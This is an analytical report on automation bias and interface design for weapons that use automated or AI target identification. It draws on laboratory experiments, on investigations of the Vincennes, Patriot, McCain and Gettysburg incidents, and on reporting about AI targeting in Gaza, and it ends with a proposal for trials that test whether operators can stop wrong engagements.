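Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software raised no alert.

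### Approving what the machine proposes

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

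Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. The group was the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, everyone could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9 per cent. But the totals behind these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. A statistical model restricted to wrong advice gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. These rates are more relevant to a weapon because they estimate how often a wrong label would change a person's mind.

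Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as aversion to algorithms. This figure probably overstates the distrust. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so people who agreed with the AI from the start seem to have been counted as rejecting its advice. The number of rounds supports this reading. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It would include far fewer if it covered only rounds in which cadets initially disagreed with the AI.

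Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested in these conditions (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. A weapon's interface could therefore usefully show whether developers have tested the software for the present terrain and weather. This statement would have to be accurate, since it makes operators more willing to accept the software's advice.

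The difference between cadets and the public is hard to attribute to military training, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and did the task three years after the public. They were also better at it, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public and 50 per cent expected from guessing. The difference in over-reliance remained after adjusting for practice scores, but it is hard for people to check a machine's identifications if they can't identify aircraft themselves.

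*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes two simulations of decisions to kill in which a robot commented at random on people's threat identifications. The comments contained no information, but people's accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both experiments. People were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilian allies than after identifying enemies, which suggests that human approval may protect civilians somewhat better than the overall fall in accuracy implies.

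The basic finding comes from Linda Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a 1990s report to NASA. In the experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

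Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they performed better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid. A buyer who looked only at average performance would have judged the aid a success.

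The students also estimated that the aid gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of its wrong ones. Telling weapon operators that their software makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them from acting on those mistakes.

Later work supports this finding but suggests a smaller effect. Skitka's students followed about 65 per cent of wrong instructions, several times the rate in the aircraft task. One likely reason is that the students were busy with the joystick, while people identifying aircraft had nothing else to do and had already given their own answer. An operator supervising several drones is probably more like the students.

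Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* reports a similar problem with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Sixty-four students saw paper sketches of a display that listed the missiles that could reach a new target and the time left to decide. In one of each student's two trials, it also ranked the three best options. For half the students, an intelligence message that the ranking algorithm couldn't take into account made its recommendation wrong.

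The students decided faster with the ranking but no more accurately overall, and they made more errors when the ranking was wrong. The size of this effect is uncertain because each student saw the ranking only once. The researchers also compared right and wrong rankings with a statistical test meant for paired answers, although the answers seem to have come from different people.

Better software might not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more over-reliance when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a classifier's error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent, but its operators, who now rarely see an error, catch 50 per cent of the errors instead of 80 per cent. The share of all labels that are wrong and get past the operators then falls from 2 to 1 per cent, but it would have fallen to 0.4 per cent if the operators had stayed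 as alert as before.

 

These results strengthen the case for trials before a standard counts a person's approval as a safeguard.

### Taking over when automation fails

An operator may also have to take over a task that the software normally performs. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning describe its selection criteria as reasonable, though they doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces.

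The meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the software worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and slightly lower workload (−0.24), though the workload results varied between experiments.

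The trade-off was sharpest when software went from analysing information to selecting an action. For example, a drone operator's software crosses this boundary when it goes from outlining the vehicles in view to recommending which one to attack. In experiments that crossed the boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them measured it, so the figure is a weak basis for a firm rule. The correlations are also based on ranks, so they don't show how much worse people performed.

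An experiment with a simulated weapon-release task supports leaving the last step to a person. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), the computer located and identified targets, then either released the weapon itself or left the release to the pilot. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those under full automation. This suggests that making the release decision kept them more alert, though it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrongly identified target.

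Cummings and Guerlain had already divided the work between software and operator in much the same way. After their test, they decided that the next Tomahawk prototype would automatically find every missile able to reach a new target, but would not recommend one. Searching through as many as 128 missiles is tedious and follows clear rules, but choosing among the candidates may depend on information the software doesn't have.

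A minimum standard could copy this division for weapons that leave enough time for a decision, though operators would lose the help of correct recommendations. The division wouldn't suit an interceptor battery with only seconds to fire. Its designers would have to accept that crews will be less ready to take over, and to rely more on limits set beforehand.

### Showing reasons and confidence

Researchers call software transparent when it shows why it recommends something. The US Army Research Laboratory tested transparency in an experiment described in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Sixty people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town while watching for threats and answering messages. A software assistant suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot the wrong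 ones.

| What the assistant displayed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| The recommendation only | 3.25 |
| The recommendation and its reason | 1.14 |
| The recommendation, its reason and the age of the information | 2.65 |

The reason let people check the suggestion. If the assistant suggested avoiding a street because of activity there, but the commander had just reported the street clear, the mistake was easy to see. Reading the reason didn't take significantly longer. Average decision times for the wrong suggestions were between three and four seconds in all three groups.

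Showing the age of the information removed most of this benefit. A four-hour-old report may or may not still be accurate, and the display gave people no way to tell. Wright and colleagues concluded that this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the assistant. This is a problem for weapon designers, because the age of a sighting matters a great deal when a target can move. An interface might work better if it stated what the age implies, such as "this vehicle could now be anywhere within 5 kilometres", but the experiment didn't test that.

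In a second experiment, people also received information about the alternative route. The assistant's reasons then had little effect on over-reliance, and differences between individuals mattered more. Reasons may therefore help most when operators lack other evidence.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues studied transparency with fleets of uncrewed vehicles. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people who saw more of the software's reasoning accepted good advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload. But they were no better at rejecting bad advice, the ability that matters most for preventing a wrongful attack.

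This result may be consistent with the convoy experiment, which compared some explanation with none, while the later study compared high transparency with medium transparency. Some explanation may help people catch errors, and further detail may mainly help them work faster.

The form of the explanation probably matters too. The 2023 study used icons and graphics, and its discussion suggests that this is why workload fell, whereas some earlier text-based displays had slowed people down. A weapon standard could reasonably recommend a symbol on the map over a paragraph beside it.

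Displaying the software's confidence seems less useful. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that transparency improved decisions, but telling people whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make them more accurate. Two military studies summarised in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* found that more transparency raised trust only up to a point, and that adding uncertainty to the display didn't raise it further. That may be appropriate, since an operator should trust an uncertain system less. But designers can't assume that showing "72 per cent" beside a label will make operators check whether the label is right.

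Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effect of extra information from that of a recommendation. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, even though people without a recommendation seemed to study the information more closely. The researchers had expected the information to help those people most. Recommendations also made decisions faster and more accurate. These results complicate the case for removing recommendations from weapon displays. If the software is usually right and the operator has little time, showing information without a recommendation could lead to worse decisions.

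*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether explanations written by a language model helped people use AI predictions in two civilian tasks, predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Some participants saw a model-written analysis of each case in one of two formats, and others saw none. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy, how often they accepted wrong AI predictions or how often they rejected correct ones. These tasks differ greatly from targeting, but the result is a reason to test written justifications for each target before accepting them as a safeguard.

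### Making operators check

If operators don't check the software unprompted, the interface or the procedure could make them, most simply by telling them to. In a second experiment, Skitka varied the training and display for 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

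Neither the prompt nor the order to verify significantly reduced errors. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also had to solve arithmetic problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. With only eight crews in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little support to a clause that relies on a warning label or a second signature.

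Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style automation to pilots who flew with electronic cockpits, and made some of them accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may already have been more careful, so the result doesn't show that an army could create the feeling by recording operators' names. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a good reason for a weapon to record what was on the screen.

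A stronger method is to make operators commit to their own judgment before they see the software's. Everyone in the aircraft task did this, which may help explain why wrong advice changed relatively few answers, but the experiment can't show how much it contributed because there was no group that didn't do it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. According to the review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

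Making an independent first judgment takes time. People in the aircraft task had at least seven seconds for theirs, which would be about a third of the time available for a 20-second decision. A forced pause or a required written reason would also take time. The operator of a drone circling above a parked lorry has that time, but a missile defence crew often doesn't, so a standard could require an independent first judgment only for planned attacks and slow searches.

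Requiring operators to check each recommendation does not prevent errors of omission, because in those cases the software has made no recommendation. Designers can make the software raise alerts more readily, but it will then raise more false alarms. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that misses and false alarms affect operators' behaviour differently, and that it has been unclear whether this is because of trust or because one kind of error is easier to notice. Until researchers settle this, a weapon's developer should probably have to report the rates of both misses and false alarms instead of a single accuracy figure.

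### Students, crews and training

Most of this evidence comes from people who don't operate weapons. In the 2014 meta-analysis, 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. A trained crew knows its equipment, has practised together and has far more reason to be careful than a student earning course credit. The West Point results are consistent with this, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as their civilian peers.

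Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. They argue that researchers should study complex work settings directly and draw design principles from what they observe. If they are right, a correlation from a simulated gauge-watching task is weak evidence about a missile battery connected to radars, other batteries and a headquarters.

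Professional experience doesn't eliminate automation bias. Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found it in two-person crews. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Laboratory experiments may also understate the risk in some ways. Skitka's students were not under fire, and they met 12 failures in little more than an hour, whereas a crew might go months without seeing one.

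The evidence for training is promising but narrow. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This was the only measure that worked, but the students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions, and the training had no effect on how many events they missed.

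Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore leave soldiers more confident in the software without making them better at judging it.

Practice with automation failures may work better than lectures. In one laboratory experiment on how automation bias develops, experiencing a failure affected people more than a run of correct performance by the automation did. None of the experiments in the meta-analysis included such practice, so their participants may have done worse after a failure than a well-prepared crew would.

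Operators' skills fade, crews change, and an army in a hurry can shorten a training course, while a display stays the same for every crew. But operators can't learn from a display what the software tends to get wrong. It seems sensible to require good design first and to treat any trial result as valid only for crews with the same training as those tested.

The table rates evidence by how well it supports a weapon standard, so a consistent result from students doing civilian tasks gets a lower rating than it would for other purposes.

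| Design feature | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of the software's proposals | Stops some errors but lets many through | Strong that it is incomplete, weak on the rate for trained crews |
| Recommending an action | Faster decisions, and better ones when the advice is right, but more errors when it is wrong | Moderate |
| Leaving the choice of action to the operator | Better takeover after a failure, worse routine performance | Moderate for the trade-off, weak for the exact boundary |
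| A short reason with each recommendation | Better use of good advice, with mixed results on rejecting bad advice | Moderate |
| Details whose meaning is unclear, such as the age of a report | Can bring over-reliance back | Weak to moderate, from one laboratory |
| A confidence rating | No gain in accuracy | Weak |
| Analysis written by a language model | No significant change | Weak, from civilian tasks |
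| "Verify" prompts, orders to verify, or a second crew member | No significant change | Weak, from one experiment with small groups |
| The operator's own judgment before the software's | Probably less over-reliance, at a cost of several seconds | Weak to moderate, mostly indirect |
| Training about automation bias | Fewer wrong instructions followed, no change in missed events | Weak to moderate |

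## What accidents and combat use show about interface design

Accident investigators have to reconstruct errors from recordings and testimony, but the crews they study were trained and in real danger.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's computer tapes with the crew's testimony, in places second by second.

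| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing from take-off, and above 12,000 feet when the captain turned the firing key | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a type that any aircraft can transmit | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civil air corridor | Turning into an attack position |

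The misidentification seems to have begun with a manual step in the interface. A supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which the equipment accepted identification signals stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield could have sent the signal that the equipment picked up. The supervisor announced an F-14, and most of the team stopped questioning the identification.

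The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched did not show altitude. Each operator could read it as a number on a small console display, listed among course, speed, range and other data. A petty officer nevertheless kept reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and eventually shouted it. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout directly in front of him.

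Medical experts attributed the misreading to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. The investigators suggested that the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. The range was falling with every report, so listeners could easily have mistaken unlabeled numbers for a falling altitude.

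The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The system had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 to match the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. It then gave 4474 to a distant American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

The 1988 investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link. But their timeline shows that a console operator selected the new track 4474 for five seconds shortly before the launch, and that the track's speed was 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew remembered. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. A design rule against reusing a track number during an engagement would be easy to adopt whether or not the explanation is correct.

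The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time directing a gun battle with small boats. The altitudes he heard were correct until the last 20 to 30 seconds. A screen showing the aircraft's altitude since take-off would have let him see it climbing steadily for minutes before he heard the first false report.

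It is uncertain whether this would have saved the airliner, and the two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed. General George Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and did not answer warnings. The radar couldn't determine the aircraft's size or type, so the captain would have had to make a judgment even with a perfect display.

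The tapes also show how awkward the firing controls were. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request radar guidance for the missiles, while an officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button in response to a "select weapon" message. He found the right one three seconds after the captain turned the key. This kind of difficulty is a poor safeguard because it took up the officer's attention without giving him a reason to reconsider the target.

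### The Patriot shootdowns

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the battery's radar.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, several of which concern the information available to the software and the crew.

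The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This was a failure of operating limits, since a narrower target profile might have prevented the alert.

The battery also sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answered to identify themselves, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, without warning its crew. The battery could not send the simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. An operator needs to know whether an aircraft failed to answer a query or the battery was unable to send it. A display could easily show the difference, and a weapon standard should probably require it to.

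The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew could have waited, and the board concluded that the software would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming while they waited, and the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, while the board considered them fully trained but said their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

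The person who approved the launch was therefore a weak check on the software, much as laboratory findings on automation bias would predict. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS that the system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that in the hands of a poorly trained crew, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, a buyer can't tell from the mode setting how much control people have.

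The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, likewise concluded that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews's account of its summary. The board also criticised identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It still judged Patriot a "substantial success" in the war, in which the system appears to have shot down nine ballistic missiles.

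### The USS John S. McCain

The American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. No weapon was involved, but the accident began with a failed handover of control, which could happen in any system with more than one control station.

According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain saw at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time, and ordered a second sailor, at the next console, to take over the throttles. While making the change on touchscreens, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. The ships collided at 5:24.

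Nothing in the steering system had broken. PassageMaker reproduces the 27 findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. The crew had also unlinked the two throttles without realising it, so when the second sailor slowed the ship, only the port engine responded, which made the ship turn faster towards the tanker.

The console had an emergency button that would have returned control to the helmsman. The board found that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it. According to the US Navy, no one on the bridge had proper training in operating the console during a steering failure. A weapon's abort button could also go unused if crews didn't recognise the situation it was for.

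The accidental transfer was possible only because the ship was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against it. Crews routinely switched to this mode because the normal steering display was "so dense that it was unusable", according to a Navy review quoted in a US Naval Institute article. In doing so, they turned off a protection whose importance they may not have understood. Testers who examined only the normal mode would have missed this risk.

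NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the Navy's poor oversight, which led to inadequate training and procedures, as the probable cause. The board did not name the touchscreens as the probable cause, but it found separately that their design made the operators' errors more likely. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the board's reasoning that mechanical throttles give immediate feedback that people can feel.

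### The USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 serving as a refuelling aircraft and narrowly missed another. The ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived.

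In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. "Forceful backup" means that sailors speak up when they think a colleague is making a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy had a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it.

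The 152-page investigation also covers equipment. Air Force Times describes a long pattern of failed equipment and rushed training. A news article reposted by Ubiratã Online says the Navy knew early in the deployment that the system the Gettysburg used to share data with other units had suffered "significant degradation". It also says fatigue may have played a part.

Like the Patriot battery in Kuwait, the cruiser Gettysburg was identifying aircraft with incomplete information. The two cases support requiring the interface to show which sources of information are missing or unreliable, beside the label they affect. Such a warning might not be enough, because the Navy already knew about the Gettysburg's problem, and operators soon stop noticing a warning that stays lit for weeks.

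flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a blog post from 2026, reports further American losses in its headline. Only an inquiry into what the crews saw could connect those losses to the design of a display.

### Which changes followed

Investigators recommended design changes after most of these accidents, but the public evidence that anyone made them is thin.

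| Case | Recommended change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Show altitude on the large screens, and whether an aircraft is ascending or descending. Make the identification zone follow the selected aircraft. Separate crucial data from the rest | The defense secretary announced changes to the displays in August 1988 |
| Tornado | Warn the aircrew of every type of identification failure, and check the equipment after take-off | Britain said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations |
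| Patriot | Rethink the automation to give operators effective control, and reconsider how expert crews must be | In 2005 the Defense Science Board still saw no robust fix for the identification problem |
| John S. McCain | Apply an existing human factors standard, ASTM F1166, when modernising controls. Use backup manual steering only in emergencies | The Navy said it would fit physical throttles on destroyers from 2020 |
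| Gettysburg | The Navy's public statement emphasises investment in people | The Navy reported "appropriate accountability actions" |

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports the announcement about the Vincennes, but the announcement doesn't show that the fleet received the new displays. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes the work of the Army research team that made the two Patriot recommendations. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying that the identification failure was "not exactly a surprise" and that the board was puzzled by the lack of support for fixing it.

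The British board could criticise Patriot's classification criteria but couldn't change them, since the weapon was American. It recommended that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did. Armies that fight beside allies therefore have an interest in how those allies' weapons are designed.

Replacing the McCain's touchscreen throttles with physical ones addresses only part of what caused the accident. Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that sailors surveyed by the Navy preferred physical throttles. With a pair of levers, sailors can easily see and feel when the engines are mismatched. But the accident began with an unintended transfer of steering, and preventing that would also require changing how the consoles exchange control. Naval Technology reports that the Navy had few specific requirements for bridge design and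 left the decisions to shipbuilders. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues more generally that confusing interfaces often result when operators first try a system at the end of development, too late to change its basic design.

### AI target recommendations and the pressure for speed

Software that recommends targets raises a different problem, because a well-designed screen helps little if the operator barely looks at it. The public evidence from Gaza consists of official statements and anonymous testimony, so it is much weaker than the ships' recordings.

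The Israeli military has said publicly that it uses AI to help produce targets. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that one system generated 100 targets a day in an earlier campaign in Gaza, where the military had previously produced about 50 a year. These figures show a large increase in output, but not how carefully people reviewed each target.

Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender in an investigation that *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published in April 2024. The officers, who spoke anonymously, said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

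The military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and Israeli rules. The written rule and the testimony could both be accurate if units didn't follow the rule, but outsiders can't establish this without records of what analysts opened and for how long.

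If the officers' figures are right, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 errors. Checking someone's sex would catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. Whether a man belonged to an armed group matters more, but checking that requires other evidence, which an analyst could not weigh reliably in 20 seconds with any screen layout.

A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of time came largely from decisions about staffing and tempo, rather than from the targets, which did not force quick decisions the way an incoming missile does. If a proper review took ten minutes, reviewing 37,000 files would take about 6,200 hours, and 26 analysts working eight hours a day could do that in a month. The ten minutes is an assumption, and some files would need much longer.

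American forces face the same pressure. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to find objects in imagery, had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its proposals. An American officer also told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Some of the saving may come from having the information in one place and some from checking less, but one officer's estimate doesn't show how much each contributed.

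An adequate interface will probably fail under strong pressure for speed unless its design limits haste or makes it visible. Software could require an analyst to open the independent evidence before the approval button works, record how long each review took, and alert a senior officer when approvals come too quickly. An army determined to hurry could still tell analysts to click through the evidence, but investigators could use the logs to check whether they had, instead of relying on disputed anonymous testimony.

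### Who gets the blame

In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident, even when the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

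Responses to the Vincennes partly fit this description. Time's headline, "Blaming Men, Not Machines", summarises the early leaks from the investigation, and the final report praised the Aegis system's performance while recommending changes to its displays. But the Navy punished nobody. The officer who passed on the false altitude also had more control than Elish's idea implies, since the correct number was on the console in front of him.

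The Patriot crew had less control. They had a minute to act, with a wrong label, missing codes and training to trust the machine. But the British investigators did not blame the crew. They said the crew had followed the rules, and they criticised the rules themselves, the software and the training. The McCain's captain is perhaps closer to the operator Elish describes. He pleaded guilty to negligence, according to Professional Mariner, while the safety board put the main responsibility on the Navy's oversight. However, he was partly to blame, because he had ignored advice to bring in a larger, more experienced watch team earlier.

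*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, argues that automation has left operators with a role that is small but impossibly complex. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise calls opacity and brittleness in military AI "upstream design problems, not operator problems".

The opposing view is that disciplined crews can manage imperfect equipment. The best evidence for it comes from the frigate Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its crew saw the aircraft climbing, and its captain judged it no threat. In its own report on the McCain, described in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report on Preventable USS Fitzgerald*, the Navy emphasised complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedures. CSET compares the Army's use of Patriot with the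 Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

This evidence has limits. The Sides was not fighting small boats at the time, and the aircraft was not heading towards it. The captain of the Sides kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the crew of the more advanced Vincennes had better information. The evidence on the Navy's practices comes from the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, which were both Aegis ships.

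Discipline and design also depend on each other. A sailor can challenge a false altitude report more easily if the correct altitude is on a screen that everyone can see. Blaming the sailor for staying silent is fair only if that information was available. A standard can't make sailors speak up, but it can require that the information they need is displayed.

### The cases that leave no file

Accident investigations can show how a design contributed to an error, but not how often that error happens. The US Army Research Laboratory puts Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the 2003 war at 18 per cent of engagements, or two out of 11. With so few engagements, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Setting a threshold from that figure, or comparing it with another weapon's, would be unwise.

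The error rate also depends on the denominator. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf area in 1988, and American warships shot down one airliner. The Navy's identification would look extremely good measured per flight and terrible measured per missile engagement. Neither rate measures how often crews corrected a wrong label.

Errors that operators catch rarely produce a long report. Suppose an air defense battery's software mislabels 100 friendly aircraft and the crew rejects 98 of the labels. The accident files would contain only the two failures, and a reader might conclude that crews always accept the software's labels. Another crew that caught only 50 of the errors would leave more files, but each would look much like the first crew's.

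The Vincennes incident was nearly one of these missing cases. The captain had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because no electronic signals confirmed that it was a fighter. If the airliner had turned or answered the radio in the next minute, the misidentification might have been recorded only in the ship's log.

Investigators also can't prove that a different display would have changed the outcome, because they can't rerun the accident with altitude on the big screen. They can only show that the necessary information existed and that the design made it easy to miss. To learn how often crews catch errors, armed forces would need to keep recordings of cancelled engagements and corrected labels as carefully as they keep recordings of accidents.

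## How to test whether a weapon can be controlled

Trials can measure how often people catch a weapon's mistakes, which accident records can't show. Testers plant the mistakes, so they know how many there were and can count how many the crew stopped.

### From the wording to a trial

A standard might require trained operators to stop a wrong engagement before the last stopping point in at least 95 per cent of cases. The time budget determines the last stopping point, and whoever sets the standard chooses the percentage. Almost everything else in the requirement needs a definition before anyone can run a trial. The weapon might, for example, be a drone that searches for rocket launchers and attacks what it finds unless its operator presses a stop button.

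| To settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Operators | Ordinary soldiers who have passed the standard course, two hours into a watch |
| Wrong engagements | The software labels a bus as a launcher, an ambulance takes a launcher's place, or the drone attacks outside its area |
| Surroundings | Open country, farmland and a town, by day and by night |
| Planted faults | Wrong labels, a frozen position reading, an alert that never appears |
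| Link | The real radio, with jamming in a third of the runs |
| Alert load | Two alerts at once in a third of the runs, plus routine radio messages |
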